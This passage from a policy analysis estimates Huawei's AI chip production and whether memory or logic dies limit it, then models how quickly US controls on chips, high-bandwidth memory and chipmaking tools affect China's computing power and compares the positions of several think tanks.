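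| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million dies, 4 million stacks | 800,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| A quarter fewer dies | 600,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Half as many dies | 400,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| A quarter fewer stacks | 800,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 |
| Twice as many stacks | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |

In this example, a control that deprived Huawei of a quarter of its dies would not reduce its AI chip output. Dies would limit output only if Huawei had fewer than 1 million of them, or if its memory supply grew beyond 6.4 million stacks.

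In practice, Huawei can store dies and memory and use last year's stock to cover this year's shortage. It can also redesign a chip to need less of whatever is scarce. The 96-gigabyte version of its new Ascend 950DT has four HBM stacks, half as many as the 910C. With the same 4 million stacks, Huawei could make 1 million of these chips, and the supply of dies would then limit output.

### Estimates of finished chips

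| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – | Official statement |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | – | Model of die and memory supplies |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | High end of public estimates, then assumed growth |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | Median case doubled |
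| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | – | 600,000 | – | Forecast of Chinese HBM output |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Each source of memory counted separately |

The Commerce Department and AI Frontiers figures are for China as a whole, and the others are for Huawei.

The estimates for 2025 differ partly because it is unclear which chips count as Chinese. Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips that year, most of them with dies from TSMC, according to the American Enterprise Institute. If the Commerce Department counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, its figure could be consistent with the higher estimates, but SemiAnalysis thinks the department's figure is far too low.

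McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes his high case for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier. He cites SemiAnalysis as estimating 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that looks like its forecast for 2026. His high case is therefore the more realistic one for 2025.

The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates for 2026 seem to differ by a factor of five or six. The breakdown in Epoch AI's estimate explains most of the difference.

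| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably LPDDR, the kind used in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's total forecast. SemiAnalysis had assumed that Huawei would get no more foreign memory, and had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei used LPDDR in the 950PR, which is designed for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill involves many calculations for each byte moved to or from memory, so slow memory reduces performance less than it does when the model writes its answer.

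Some of Epoch AI's numbers are weak. It estimates the amount of smuggled memory using unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative. If a smuggled stack now costs close to the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted, the same revenue would correspond to far fewer stacks.

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks high. Downing reported in late November that no Chinese company had HBM in volume production. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said systems built on the 950DT were still in testing, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Without 950DTs, Epoch AI's total would be about 1.2 million.

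There is less evidence for 2027. McGuire's figures are assumptions about growth, and he uses the high ones to show that Huawei would stay far behind even if it reached them. If Huawei made the 2 million chips he assumes as 96-gigabyte 950DTs, it would need 8 million HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026.

### Estimates of dies and memory

| Input | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
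|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC capacity at 7 nm and below, wafers a month | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
| China's output of advanced wafers a month | – | Fewer than 20,000 | – | Nikkei, February 2026 |
| CXMT wafers used for HBM a month, at year end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | Wang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| HBM stacks made by CXMT | – | About 2 million | – | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
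| HBM stacks made in China | – | About 7 million | – | AI Frontiers, February 2026 |

Epoch AI expects fewer chips than CXMT's wafer figures might suggest. CXMT reaches those rates only at the end of each year, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Most of the memory in the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore comes from wafers that CXMT started when it was making much less HBM. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets only 75% of CXMT's output, because other Chinese chip designers want it too.

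SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM limits China's AI chip output far more than logic does. It calculated that Chinese HBM would be enough for at most 300,000 910Cs in 2026, while SMIC could supply dies for more than 5 million.

Nikkei's lower figure implies at most 240,000 wafers a year, and Huawei's phones could use almost 190,000 of them. At roughly 50 good Ascend 950 dies per wafer, the other 50,000 would yield about 2.5 million dies, or 1.25 million chips at two dies per chip. That is fewer than the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects, so SMIC's wafers could already limit the total number of chips while HBM limits how many of them are 950DTs.

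Beijing could ease a shortage of wafers much faster than a shortage of HBM. Halving the wafers used for Huawei's phones would free enough for about 2.4 million more AI chips. SemiAnalysis points out that Oppo and Xiaomi still get their phone processors from TSMC, so Chinese shoppers could buy their phones instead. China has no similar supply of HBM to redirect. To make more, CXMT would have to convert production lines and learn to stack the dies reliably.

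Huawei has also been using up its stockpile of TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis estimates originally held more than 2.9 million. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. Huawei therefore depends much more on SMIC now than it did in 2025.

Packaging is the hardest part of the model to estimate because none of these sources gives China's annual capacity. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength, since Chinese firms have done it for decades. It assumes that 20% of chips fail in packaging when it estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei has used. Each failed 910C wastes eight stacks of HBM, so fewer packaging failures would also allow more chips to be made from the same memory supply.

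### China's share of AI computing power

IAPS says China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same range for China's capacity relative to the US-led chip industry's. Neither shows its calculation. The range must refer to computing power rather than the number of chips, because 1.5 million Huawei chips would be about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

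Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their processing speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100 and its Ascend 950 as about 0.5. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's at the central estimates and 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei.

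The lower range makes sense if it leaves out chips with foreign memory. Huawei's 990,000 chips with Chinese memory amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Google also makes AI chips, and McGuire estimates that its output equaled about a third of Nvidia's in 2025. If that ratio held in 2026, the chips with Chinese memory would come to about 1.6% of the two American companies' combined output, and all of Huawei's chips to just under 3%.

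McGuire gets similar results from different assumptions. In his high case, Huawei's computing power is 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his median case, the percentage falls to 1%.

### How far behind the best chips are

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and that this would fall to 4% by the end of 2027 based on the companies' roadmaps. In his article a month later, the best American chip in 2027 was 17 times as powerful as the best Chinese one, which puts the Chinese chip at about 6%. These figures compare single chips and don't account for how many are made.

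Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has since widened the gap with Nvidia. Its total processing performance is about 8,000, compared with 12,500 for the older 910C. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at about 54,000, so the Ascend 950 has about 15% of the B300's processing power.

The lower score, which McGuire saw as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling, understates the 950's performance. The 950 can calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which many newer models use, at about 1,000 trillion operations a second. The 910C has to use 16-bit numbers for the same work and performs about 750 trillion operations a second.

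Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip, the 960DT, forward by nine months, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that the chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950. If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei promised in its roadmap, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT. Nvidia's still larger Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028. McGuire's figure of 4% for the end of 2027 therefore looks too low, and about 11% is more likely if Huawei delivers on time.

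The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, half the B300's rate, although the 950PR reads only 1.6. Epoch AI thought the 950DT might match the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of about $20,000. But Reuters reported that Huawei was asking $37,000 or more in September. At that price, a buyer gets only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as with a $40,000 B300.

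Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### A check from one data centre

Another way to test the production estimates is to look for the chips in data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They worked out its computing power as follows:

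1. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove. Four buildings had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour and moving fans. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, with about 170 megawatts.
3. They used Huawei's estimated sales, and a four-month delay between sale and installation, to infer which chips were inside. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
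4. They converted these chips into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

They estimate that Horinger has used about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That is a plausible share for one of China's largest sites. If Huawei had shipped only 200,000 chips in 2025, this one campus would hold more than half a year's output.

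Huawei's claims also favour the higher estimates. The company says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). At 384 chips each, those systems would contain more than 384,000 chips.

Horinger is only a partial check, because Cottier and Bye relied on Epoch AI's own sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings. The interval is also wide, and satellite images cannot show whether SMIC or TSMC made the dies. Evidence from the site supports an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips a year, but it is not enough to determine whether Huawei made 600,000 or 800,000 in 2025.

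The campus is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 104,000 H100-equivalents once the fourth building opens this December, and 141,000 in early 2028 after a building for Ascend 950s opens. Huawei may be expanding faster elsewhere. 凤凰网 reports that Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, which would be about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

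### Why memory is probably the limit

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both conclude that HBM limits Huawei's production. Their conclusions are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer forecasts from SemiAnalysis.

The behaviour of Huawei and Beijing supports the view that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the limiting shortage. In the trade talks of 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM. According to SemiAnalysis, they did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Huawei then designed its highest-volume chip of 2026 to work without HBM, although this cut the chip's bandwidth to half that of the 910C.

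Prices are harder to interpret. The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September, according to TrendForce, even though the chip probably contains no HBM. Ordinary memory also became more expensive, and customers who could not get a 950DT may have bought the 950PR instead. A shortage of SMIC's wafers would also raise the price.

The American Enterprise Institute calls logic the most consequential bottleneck because it is the hardest part for China to replicate. This claim is about the long run, since China already has enough lithography machines for Huawei's 2026 target. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, confirms that supply limits the company's sales but does not say which part is short. He expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later, according to 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*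 (2026).

Strong evidence indicates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits the number of chips suited to training models and generating answers quickly. The evidence on whether memory or wafers limit Huawei's total chip output is much weaker, because estimates of SMIC's advanced output differ by a factor of three.

### What would move the bottleneck

If China got more HBM from any source, the supply of logic dies would soon limit its AI chip output. Epoch AI considers a deliberately extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers. The memory would cost more than $40 billion and be enough for about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. If each chip had two logic dies and roughly the speed of an H100, Huawei would also need about 22 million of these dies, which would take up a large part of SMIC's advanced capacity.

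CXMT's expansion will have a similar effect more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia nearly 200 times the total processing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in processing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Nvidia's lead would still be about 100 times, but weak processors would account for almost as much of it as scarce memory.

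Huawei could respond by putting more logic in each chip. That would use its memory better but require more of SMIC's wafers. In the example of 1.6 million dies and 4 million stacks, using four dies per chip instead of two would cut the number of chips Huawei could make from its dies from 800,000 to 400,000. It would still have enough memory for 500,000, so logic would become the limit even though SMIC was making as many dies as before.

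## How soon does each control take effect, and which should come first?

A ban on AI chip sales takes only months to reduce the computing power China adds. A ban on chipmaking tools does little at first, because fabs keep the machines they have, but its effect grows with every year that China would otherwise have expanded its fabs. Which control matters more depends mainly on how far ahead a government is looking. The two work better together, because a ban on chips gives China more reason to make its own and a ban on tools limits how many it can make.

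### How long each control takes

If China imports a million chips a year and the United States stops the sales, China adds a million fewer chips that year but keeps those it already has. Stopping the sale of an etching machine reduces China's chip output in every later year the machine would have run, but not this year.

Erich Grunewald, co-author of the 2025 estimate of chip smuggling, set out the delays in a comment on the forum post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*. AI developers need 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. A ban on chips would therefore start to affect new Chinese models after one to two years, and the running of existing models sooner. Grunewald expected tool controls introduced in 2025 to reduce chip output from the late 2020s and affect AI models one to two years after that. He expected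 controls on most other items, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and design software, to take effect between those times.

| Control | Rough time until China has fewer or weaker chips | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Months | Deliveries already under way |
| HBM | About a year after the December 2024 ban | Stockpiles |
| Design software | About two years | Designs already in progress |
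| Servicing | One to two years | Spare parts and local engineers |
| New chipmaking tools | Three to five years | Machines already installed or in storage |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Longer still | Chinese tools first have to reach the fabs |

Grunewald's best evidence on tool controls is the 2019 EUV ban, which he thinks was visibly holding SMIC back by 2023. By his estimates of the delays, a new chip control imposed in December 2026 would affect Chinese models by 2028, and a new tool control imposed then would affect them around 2031.

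The slowest control therefore has to start earliest, which is difficult for an agency that waits for proof. In December 2024 BIS left some Huawei plants off the Entity List. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that some of the plants were not yet operating, so it was unclear whether they would make advanced chips. In the interview *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out that a fab has most of its equipment by the time it makes its first chips. TSMC, for example, was buying machines in 2025 for chips that would appear in 2026. Gregory Allen of CSIS, in the same interview, compared BIS to a court that presumes innocence. He would prefer it to act like a security service, which withdraws a suspected spy's clearance before anyone has proved the case.

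### A simple model

Suppose China imports 40 units of computing power a year. It also makes 10 units itself, and this output grows by 50% a year if its fabs can buy foreign tools and by 10% if they cannot. Ending imports costs China 40 units every year. The cost of ending tool sales in year *n* is the difference between the two growth paths:

loss = 10 × (1.5ⁿ − 1.1ⁿ)

| Year | Output with new tools | Output without | Lost that year to a tool ban | Total lost to a tool ban | Total lost to a chip ban |
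|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 23 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 80 |
| 3 | 34 | 13 | 20 | 35 | 120 |
| 4 | 51 | 15 | 36 | 71 | 160 |
| 5 | 76 | 16 | 60 | 131 | 200 |
| 6 | 114 | 18 | 96 | 227 | 240 |
| 7 | 171 | 19 | 151 | 378 | 280 |

From the fifth year, China loses more each year under the tool ban than under the chip ban, and its total loss is greater from the seventh. Over the next three years, the chip ban would impose more than three times the loss that the tool ban would, which favors the chip ban for a government that cares only about that period.

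The 50% growth rate is a compromise between very different forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third each year from 2025 to 2027, while Epoch AI expects the number of chips Huawei makes to nearly double in 2026. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | Tool ban costs more per year from | Tool ban costs more in total from |
|---|---|---|
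| None | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| With foreign tools, output grows by a third a year | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| With foreign tools, output doubles every year | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| With Chinese tools alone, output grows by 30% a year | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| China has stockpiled three years' worth of tools | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| China has stockpiled five years' worth of tools | Year 7 | Year 9 |
| Imports are 25 units a year | Year 4 | Year 5 |
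| Imports are 10 units a year | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Imports start at 40 and also grow by 50% a year | Never | Never |

Faster Chinese progress can strengthen the case for a tool ban if it depends on foreign machines, but it can weaken the case if it comes from Chinese machines, because a ban would then prevent less of it.

The stockpile matters less than critics of late controls might expect. Allen estimated in late 2024 that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, but in the model this postpones the tool ban's advantage by only one or two years, because the ban prevents so much growth after the stockpile runs out. The stockpile weakens the policy much more if the decisive years for AI come before it runs out.

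The result depends most on imports. IAPS's figures imply that the full quota of H200s would be at least 2.5 times China's baseline, or at least 25 units. But Beijing has kept most of the licensed chips out, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. As long as that lasts, a US ban on H200-class chips takes little away from China, and the 10-unit case may be closer to the truth. If Beijing let companies buy freely, imports could grow quickly, because the US quota rises with sales to American customers. The chip ban might then stay ahead for as long as anyone can usefully forecast.

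Among other simplifications, the model treats all units as equal, although American chips will keep improving faster than Chinese ones. That difference is another reason to expect the value of imports to rise. The model also assumes that both bans would be fully effective, and neither would be.

### Who would put which layer first

Most supporters of export controls want some at every layer, but they disagree about where to be strictest and where to use up the goodwill of allies and companies. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, traces the core of the debate to when people expect transformative AI. Some expect it within two or three years, and others think it will take a decade or more.

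#### Equipment first

Chris McGuire calls tool controls the most decisive leverage the United States has over China in technology. He testified that Washington can ration advanced chips only while China cannot make them, and that if China learns to, every control further along the chain loses its force, including those on data centres and AI models. Allen likewise told Schneider that restricting chips has no strategic value if China can produce them itself. Both men also support chip controls, but think they depend on tool controls.

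This is a variant of the chokepoint argument that Khan and Flynn made in 2020, and the model supports it for horizons beyond about five years. But "no strategic value" is too strong. Even a chip ban that worked only until Chinese fabs caught up would leave China short of computing power during the years that might matter most.

#### Chips first

Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, published in spring 2026, argues for denying China computing power now, focusing on the power needed to run AI models for customers rather than to train them. The Chinese company Zhipu had to limit daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier level because demand overwhelmed its servers, and DeepSeek's service regularly slowed down. An H200 is a generation or more behind the best American chips but good enough to relieve this kind of shortage.

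Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, also objects to selling chips. She told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that China wants to be self-reliant but cannot yet make enough advanced AI chips, so American sales give it "a bridge" until it can. In the model, these sales are the 40 units a year that China can use while its own output is still small.

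The main difficulty for this position is how good Chinese models have been. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality, although they may have made it harder to serve models to large numbers of users. It also relayed media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, and suggested that badly run data centres owned by state companies might be part of the reason. If so, some Chinese companies were short of chips while others wasted them, and better management could have made up for part of the ban.

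The success of DeepSeek's early models is weak evidence against chip controls. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, date the first real restrictions to October 2023, because the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell chips that were almost as good as the banned ones. The Institute for Progress adds that DeepSeek trained on American chips it could buy legally because the restrictions came late. Chip controls take one to two years to affect models, so even a perfect ban in October 2023 would barely have affected a model released around the end of 2024. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to innovate. An article in The Wire China counters that if having less computing power led to better research, the poorest start-ups would be ahead of the companies that spend the most on chips.

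The forum post objects to putting chip controls first for a different reason. It argues that chips will go to whoever can earn the most from them, through smugglers or rented data centres, and that the countries that benefit will be those that use AI most widely. One reply in the comments is that a ban does not have to stop every chip, because a country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI agents, even if both countries have equally good models. After Grunewald's comments, the author accepted that chip controls would probably matter, but still thought tool controls would come too late for anyone who expected the decisive developments by 2029 or 2030.

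That objection applies even more to new tool controls in December 2026, except for controls on servicing, which affect machines already running. People who want equipment restrictions to take effect soon therefore have more reason to push for a servicing ban than for a ban on new machines.

#### Memory first

A February 2026 AI Frontiers article argues for stricter controls on HBM to slow Chinese AI chip production. The United States can withhold HBM from Huawei without affecting the rest of the supply chain. The article also proposes controls on more of the machines used to make HBM, and urges BIS to issue new rules quickly rather than wait for every ally to agree, so that Chinese companies have less time to stockpile.

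The model can include memory. Suppose Chinese memory is enough for only 5 of the 15 units that China's fabs could otherwise make in the first year, and that the supply doubles every year. A memory ban then has the following effect:

| Year | Output without a ban | Output with Chinese memory only | Lost to a memory ban | Lost to a tool ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 23 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
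| 3 | 34 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 51 | 40 | 11 | 36 |
| 5 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 60 |

The memory ban has more effect than the tool ban for the first two years, but none by the fifth. This resembles Epoch AI's forecast, in which HBM limits Huawei's output now and weak processors limit it from 2028. In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s, compared with just under 1 million in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. By 2030, a memory ban would have lost most of its effect.

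A memory ban is thus the quickest way to limit the chips China makes, but a chip ban denies it more computing power in the model's early years, because China imports much more than it produces. If Beijing keeps refusing imports, that advantage shrinks and a memory ban becomes the best short-term option. Tool controls on CXMT could keep the memory ban effective for longer by slowing the growth of Chinese memory production.

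#### Selling chips but not tools

In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025), Ben Thompson proposes letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei use TSMC's fabs again, while closing the loopholes in the equipment controls. He argues mainly that China would have more to lose by attacking Taiwan if it depended on TSMC. He also wants to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Thompson admits that his proposal would "unleash" Chinese AI, and that a stricter equipment ban might produce Chinese competitors to Western toolmakers.

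The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, proposes a milder version. In *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), ITIF considers allied restrictions on equipment far more effective than blanket bans on chips. Its plan in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (December 2025) would make American companies wait 6 or 12 months before taking Chinese orders for a new chip, and would bar sales to organisations that threaten US security. Income from these sales would pay for American research, and Chinese chipmakers would have fewer customers at home. But after the wait China could buy as many chips as it liked, so the plan would keep very little of a chip ban's short-term effect.

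#### Doubting every layer

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China's technology industry, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (2026) that the controls have hurt American toolmakers, sped up Chinese substitution and covered far more than the most sensitive technology. He would replace fixed thresholds with a scale that moves up as technology improves, and he criticizes the government for doing no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* had earlier called the idea that allies could significantly slow China "a hypothesis". Chatham House compares the chip trade to the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers have helped grow despite export controls.

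Triolo's argument about the harm from China's response deserves the most attention, and a model that measures only computing power can't account for it. He believes that American controls led Beijing to build its own licensing system for rare earths, which American missile makers and car companies need. A tool ban that saves 60 units of computing power in its fifth year could still do more harm than good if China's response did enough damage in the first. His evidence that the controls have not slowed China is less convincing. He cites the steady release of good Chinese models, but China might have released more or better ones with unrestricted chips.

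The table compares the positions by layer. A dash means that the text takes no clear position.

| Text | AI chips | HBM | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Restrict | Restrict CXMT | First priority |
| Asia Society | First priority | Keep controls | Keep controls |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | – | First priority | Tighten, especially for memory |
| Stratechery | Sell the best | – | Tighten |
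| ITIF | Sell after a wait | – | Keep the most advanced controls |
| Triolo | Sell on a sliding scale | Lift controls, according to Asia Society | Oppose further controls |

### How the controls affect one another

According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, chip controls are meant to limit Chinese AI, controls on tools and design software are meant to keep China from making its own chips, and component controls are meant to keep it from making its own tools. Each control thus protects another from Chinese substitutes, but also gives China a reason to develop them.

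The simplest version of the model assumes that the two bans don't affect each other, so their effects add up. But a chip ban might lead Chinese companies to order more from Huawei, and Beijing to spend more on fabs. To see how much this matters, suppose the extra orders and spending raise the growth of Chinese output from 50% to 70% a year if fabs can buy foreign tools, and from 10% to 15% if they cannot. The figures below are the computing power China adds.

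| Policy | Year 1 | Year 5 | Five-year total | Five-year total if a chip ban speeds up Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and tools | 55 | 116 | 398 | 398 |
| Block chips, sell tools | 15 | 76 | 198 | 321 |
| Sell chips, block tools | 51 | 56 | 267 | 267 |
| Block both | 11 | 16 | 67 | 78 |

Blocking chips alone denies China more computing power over five years than blocking tools alone, unless the chip ban raises growth above about 62%. The extra growth is enough to reverse the order. With that growth, China would add 142 units of computing power in the fifth year of a chip ban, compared with 116 if the United States had sold it everything.

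If the United States also blocks tools, the faster growth makes little difference. A chip ban then removes about 190 units over five years, compared with 77 if China can still buy tools. Strict tool controls are therefore worth more when chips are also restricted, and they keep the chip ban from backfiring.

The assumed response is probably too strong for the next year or two. More orders would not help Huawei until it has more memory, and Beijing is already refusing American chips, which gives Huawei much of the benefit of a ban. The response is more plausible after 2028, when memory should be less scarce.

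#### Blocking chips while selling tools

From October 2023 until the H200 decision, US and allied policy came fairly close to this combination. The United States blocked Nvidia's best chips while ASML sold China record numbers of immersion machines. China had less computing power in the short term but gained the equipment to make more chips later. Flynn warned against this order in 2020, and it suits only a government that expects the next few years to be decisive.

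#### Selling chips while blocking tools

With this combination, China starts with almost as much computing power as it would have without any controls, but its total hardly grows. Imports still make up 71% of its supply in the fifth year, compared with 35% if it can also buy tools. Thompson wants this dependence, which Washington could later use by threatening to stop the sales.

AI Frontiers found signs of this effect in 2025, arguing that tool controls had kept Chinese companies interested in American chips because SMIC could not make enough alternatives. Its 2026 article on memory applies the same reasoning to the H200. If Huawei could get all the HBM it wanted, it could more easily offer a better chip, and Chinese companies would have less reason to buy from Nvidia.

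The plan has two weaknesses. First, Beijing can decline to become dependent, as it did with most of the H200s in 2026, although this leaves China with less computing power. Second, the chips that China does buy may not replace Huawei's. Asia Society expects that if Chinese companies had more Nvidia chips, Huawei could export its own. Those exports would give Huawei the foreign customers that the sale of American chips was supposed to deny it. In mid-2025, however, Huawei's exports were negligible, and its only announced deal outside China, for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, had fallen through.

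A threat to stop selling also loses value over time, because the chips already sold keep working for years and Chinese toolmakers would keep improving. Washington would have an unknown amount of time to carry out the threat, starting once the tool ban had held back Chinese production long enough to make the loss painful and ending when China could replace the imports.

#### Blocking both

In the model, blocking both chips and tools leaves China with 11 units in the first year and 16 in the fifth. The chip ban accounts for most of the reduction early on, and the tool ban contributes more later. This difference in timing is the main reason to keep chip controls, even for someone who thinks equipment matters more. A tool ban adopted in December 2026 would have little effect on Chinese AI until about 2031, and until then only controls on chips, memory and perhaps servicing could limit China's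 computing power.
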